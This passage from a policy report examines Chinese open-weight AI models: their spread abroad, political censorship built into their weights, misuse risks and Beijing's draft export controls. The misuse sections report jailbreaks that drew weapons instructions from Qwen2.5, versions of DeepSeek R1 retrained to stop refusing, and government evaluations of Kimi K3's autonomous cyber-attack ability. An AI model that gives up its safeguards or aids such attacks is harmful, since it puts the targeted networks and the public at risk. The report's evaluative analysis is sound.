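Much of this use was in China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers linked to a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Among papers with no visible link to China, the share was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023, so the models have spread abroad quickly. Still, researchers without a Chinese link used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones. The study does not separate Africa or Latin America from Europe and the United States, and Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

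Claims about the Global South go well beyond this evidence. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist at Baidu, says Africans use DeepSeek and a few other Chinese models "far more than American models". Gardels quotes him in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* but gives no figure and names no project. The Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal describes "tangible results worldwide", citing download totals. Ng may be right, but nobody has published the data that would show it.

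### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic used export controls to keep the company's two strongest models, including Fable 5, off the market from 12 June to 1 July. During that time, anyone who had built a service on them had to find a replacement.

Washington had no control over downloaded weights, and Ng argues that the episode made many governments more anxious to secure their own supply of AI and more interested in open weights. CEPA, an American think tank, also sees open weights as attractive because users of American closed models have to accept that Washington can change the terms at any time.

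The downloaded models were not as good as the ones Anthropic had withdrawn. Ng himself says American closed models are ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the "currently available" models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may not have included the two Anthropic had withdrawn. A ministry that translated forms or answered routine questions could have switched to GLM with little loss, but a company that relied on Fable 5 for difficult programming probably could not. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July, but it needs more hardware than most institutions own.

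Ministries that rent an open model from an American cloud company have less protection, since the US government could order that company to stop serving them. They could then move to a host in another country that offers the same weights, which Anthropic's customers could not do. Open models therefore protect quite well against a sudden loss of access to software, but they do much less to offset US chip controls.

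### Does adoption create dependence?

Many American analysts worry about the influence China may gain. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) treat open models as a source of soft power, the ability to influence others by attraction. They think China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology and infrastructure, and that the United States needs a strategy to counter this.

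It is uncertain how much influence a country gains by offering a free model. A programmer in Lagos who uses Qwen to sort invoices may not know or care where it was made. Ng worries that a model's answers can reflect the political values of the country that trained it. But most people use AI through a chatbot, and Luong cites another RAND study that found 93% of visits to leading American and Chinese chatbots in August 2025 went to American ones. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, also from RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) doubt that AI diplomacy affects everyday users' choices much, though they think it may matter for government partnerships and large corporate deals.

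Luong's economic argument rests on two feedback loops. In the first, developers around the world adapt Chinese models and publish the results, which Chinese companies learn from, and the next models attract more developers. In the second, factories and robotics firms that use the models collect data from their machines and use it to make better models. Luong expects the loops to reinforce each other and fears that Chinese models could become the standard foundation for AI in other countries.

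The first loop does reach other countries. If programmers in Kampala and Singapore fix Qwen's faults in their languages and publish the fixes, Alibaba can use them for free, but so can Google or a start-up in Nairobi. The second loop depends mostly on factories in China. When a ministry elsewhere runs a model on its own server, the data it produces stays with the ministry and does not go back to the developer. Luong's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about Chinese manufacturing than as a warning to countries that download the weights.

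Those countries can also replace the models. AI Singapore built models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma before it turned to Qwen. Developers in general switch quickly. Llama had looked like the standard foundation too, but Lambert and Brand found that its share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, or their models fell behind, users could leave Qwen just as fast.

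Replacing a model still takes work. An institution can repeat its adaptation on another model if it has kept its training text and tests, but it has to start again if it kept only the finished weights. Owning a copy also does not guarantee a better one next year, and the field moves so fast that an old model soon looks weak. A country therefore depends on its supplier for the next release, as it would with any foreign supplier.

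### Clouds and chips

A ministry that uses DeepSeek's API is in a much weaker position than one with a copy of the weights, because DeepSeek controls the service. Renting computers from Alibaba to run Qwen gives the ministry more control, but leaving would be expensive because it would have to move its databases and retrain its staff.

Chips are even harder to replace, because buyers keep them for years and engineers write software to suit them. Most open models work best on Nvidia's chips, according to Hugging Face, but Chinese companies increasingly release models that also support Chinese chips. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that China is pursuing a "full-stack approach", from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. An expert quoted by War on the Rocks thinks China wants to embed its technology in developing countries' AI systems.

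Malaysia came close to buying several layers of Chinese AI technology at once. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would combine DeepSeek's models with Huawei's chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. The models alone would hardly have been a problem, since Malaysia could have run them on American chips. Countries that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have less choice, and US export controls may make a Chinese package more attractive to them.

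### American open models

In response, the US government is promoting American open models, which it called for in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. OpenAI released two the following month, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. Luong considers the US effort uncoordinated and too small, and worried in March that Meta was turning towards closed models. Daniels and Dohmen recommend more support for American open models, incentives for permissive licences, and a "recalibration" of export controls.

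The American models have done better than the total download figures suggest. Lambert and Brand compared models with others of similar size, so that small ones did not dominate the results. OpenAI's larger open model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had fewer than expected. There is clearly demand for good American open models. If the United States keeps producing them, a ministry that worries about relying on Qwen will have an alternative, and Chinese companies will have one more reason to keep their licences permissive.

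## Censorship, misuse and China's own export controls

Chinese regulators require developers to control what their chatbots tell the public about politics, and some of that control is built into the weights that foreigners download. A foreign government ministry that stops trusting Alibaba can replace its Qwen model with an American one, but it has to notice the problem first.

### Political content

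The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the register of public AI services. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, a company applying to the register explains how it vetted its training data and submits its test questions, along with at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. A standards committee under the regulator has published sample test questions, and it lists one about promoting democracy in Taiwan under separatism.

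Developers can meet these demands by training the model to give approved answers, which puts the bias in the weights. They can also block certain questions and answers with a separate filter. The filter stays on the company's servers, so people who download the weights don't get it.

Both kinds of control appeared in tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to the plain model on Hugging Face, which had no internet access, and to the chatbot on Kimi's international website, which could search the web. The plain model followed the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website chatbot gave balanced answers about Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom,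 using sources such as Human Rights Watch. But some of its answers on Xinjiang and Taiwan began with foreign sources, then stopped and were replaced by a refusal message, which is consistent with a filter.

Downloading a model does not necessarily remove its censorship. On several questions the downloadable version was more one-sided than the hosted one, probably because it relied only on its training, while the hosted version could search the web. Moonshot had also given the hosted version extra training, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from web search.

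Newer models can censor more than older ones. A small Qwen2.5 model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, though it followed the official line on Tibet. Its successor, Qwen3, refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Qwen3 also defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang when the researchers asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when they asked in Thai or Hindi. A ministry that tests a model only in English could therefore misjudge the answers its citizens will get in other languages.

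### Does retraining remove the bias?

Retraining seems to remove refusals more easily than it removes bias. After DeepSeek released R1, some developers published versions they had altered to stop refusing sensitive questions. Those versions answered, but their answers still favoured the official account.

Other companies have retrained Chinese models for their own markets, with similar results. Abeja, a Japanese company that receives government grants, built a model on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its answer briefly listed the allegations and added Beijing's denials. Its answers noted Japan's control of a disputed group of islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but called them Chinese territory when the researchers added the Chinese name. NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslim users built on DeepSeek V3, reverted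 to DeepSeek's original training when questions were in Chinese or contained typos.

Colville and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to the cost of thorough retraining. A company that wants a good Japanese assistant will train it on Japanese text and office tasks, and has little reason to pay for thousands of examples about Xinjiang. These cases show that ordinary retraining often leaves some of the bias behind, but not that the bias is impossible to remove.

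The researchers tested models from ten companies and found none entirely free of official influence. Because the study is qualitative and they asked each question only three times, it shows what kinds of bias occur but not how often. The bias matters much more for some uses than for others. A school that uses a model to teach Asian history could encounter it every week, while a hospital that uses the same model to sort referral letters will probably never encounter it.

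### What the models can do for an attacker

The other main objection is that criminals can download the models too. The best evidence on cyberattacks comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models but stronger than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. On 41 tasks that required turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the leading models managed on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.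 It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and the designers had made sure an attack could succeed. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access and tells it to.

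K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. For an ordinary criminal, the difference between K3 and an American model may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest. The institutes published their findings on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot was planning to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the company went ahead with the release.

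Colville and colleagues got Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 model to provide instructions for making weapons after simple attempts to get round its refusals in English, though the same attempts failed in Chinese. Alibaba seems to have fixed much of this in Qwen3, but Qwen2.5 is still available, and the fixes do not reach copies already downloaded.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

If customers misuse a model over an API, the provider can close their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Moonshot could not do the same with K3. It could delete its own files and change the licence for future versions, but existing copies would keep working, and people may have modified, renamed and uploaded them elsewhere. Someone with enough computing power can also train a model to stop refusing requests, so safeguards in the weights are weaker than safeguards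 on a server.

Defenders of openness reply that a model is only one part of an attack. Anthropic's Mythos model is known for its skill at finding software flaws, but Webster points out that Anthropic also had a team of security experts and enormous computing resources when it used the model to find serious ones. He doubts that many groups have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lack only a better open model. Developers can also reduce some risks before release, for instance by keeping information about biological weapons out of the training data.

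This is a good reply for well-protected systems, at least for now. It is weaker for small firms and town councils, since attacking them takes less skill and a model can supply some of it. It may also weaken with time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a warning from the British institute that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but the institute has no such interest.

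### How Beijing sees the risk

Chinese officials know about these dangers. In September 2025 two bodies under the internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding guide to AI risks written with experts from universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The drafters feared that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". But the only technical remedy they proposed was to better assess how flaws spread.

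Colville and colleagues suspect that parts of the framework were meant to impress foreigners. They note that one passage mentions "ideological security" in the Chinese version but not in the English one. Sheehan and Singer think the main audience was domestic, because Chinese standards bodies had quickly turned the framework's first version into plans for technical standards. Sheehan and Singer's evidence is stronger, although the framework could serve both purposes.

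By the summer of 2026, Chinese officials were discussing stricter measures. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, cites three people familiar with meetings between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which covered limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. One source said that officials had also considered treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offences. Officials also feared that Washington might use Mythos against China. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced technology, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive models.

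Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi praised openness in Shanghai. Webster argues that Xi endorsed openness and control together, although many people took his speech as a firm commitment to open weights. The second of Xi's four points was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. He expects officials to restrict open releases only if they see risks that they cannot reduce and that outweigh the benefits to China's economy and reputation. Because leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, officials may also expect any new danger to appear in the United States first, which would give them time to react.

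### The proposals of 16 October 2026

The government's next step was milder than the legal experts' plan. On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, China's list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. Of the 40, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026) set a deadline of 15 November for comments. The ministries do not seem to have issued a final catalogue by early December.

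Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, gives the thresholds for large models. Her source is a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A model would need an export licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters;
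- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Under the draft, a model trained on "important data", a category in Chinese data law for information that could affect national security, would need an export licence whatever its size. Companies could not export models trained on the more sensitive "core data" at all. The draft would also ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and of agents built mainly for defence or core government work.

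Suppose a company trains a model that has one trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token. It trains the model on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is only 9% of the computing threshold, and the model has half the parameters needed to trigger the second condition. If the company used no important data, only the model's rank could bring it under the rules. Rank is also the hardest condition to plan for. A company can work out whether it will meet the first two before training starts, but whether its model ranks in the top ten depends on which tests officials use and what rivals release.

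If the model does make the top ten, the rules that apply depend on how it leaves China, as the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained to journalists on the day of the announcement.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
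| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |

The draft applies when restricted technology moves from China to another country. API access does not move the weights. An open release does, but Xinhua quotes the ministry as saying that companies could export almost as soon as they report. The draft no longer covers weights once they are public, so a foreign bank could install a published model without Chinese approval. If the company kept the weights secret and installed a private copy for the bank, it would need a licence, and the ministry has not promised automatic approval for that case. The draft therefore makes it easier to publish a model than to sell a private copy to a foreign customer.

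### The registration rule

Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. The rule, in force since 16 October, covers sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad, and cases where a foreign owner takes control of the technology. It also applies to exports that had begun but were not yet complete. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

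The form has fields for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These suit a sale, but an open release has no single recipient and usually no price. Open releases must apparently be registered too. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had confirmed this when Stan wrote. The announcement requires only registration, so the reference to "rights" suggests that registration may work more like permission in practice.

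### Do the rules contradict the promise of openness?

Critics say China encouraged the world to rely on its models and is now preparing to restrict them. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but is "making clear that it can".

The ministry replies that the controls are narrow and that most AI technology will remain free to export, and it promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who say that companies can still export restricted technology if they follow the rules. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that the draft exempts models that are already open and gives future open releases automatic licences.

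The ministry is right if one counts models. The small models that poor institutions can afford to run are far below the size thresholds. But the controls cover the models that made Chinese AI famous. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are above the parameter threshold, so they would need a licence if their developers released them for the first time under these rules. Their successors will probably need one too, though for now it would be granted automatically.

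The draft is consistent with the 2025 Action Plan, which promised an open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". It is harder to reconcile with Xi's complaint that other countries overstretch national security, because Beijing now cites national security as a reason to control its own AI exports. But the draft is much milder than the American order against Anthropic. It does not restrict API access, and it would not stop anyone from downloading a model that a company had chosen to publish.

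But officials can stop granting these licences automatically. If they took open releases off the list of cases that qualify, the developer of a restricted model would need the ministry's approval before publishing it, and the ministry could refuse. The ministry has also promised "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for capacity building and technology sharing. That promise makes little difference while anyone can download the best models, but if Beijing tightened the rules, members might still get models that other countries could not.
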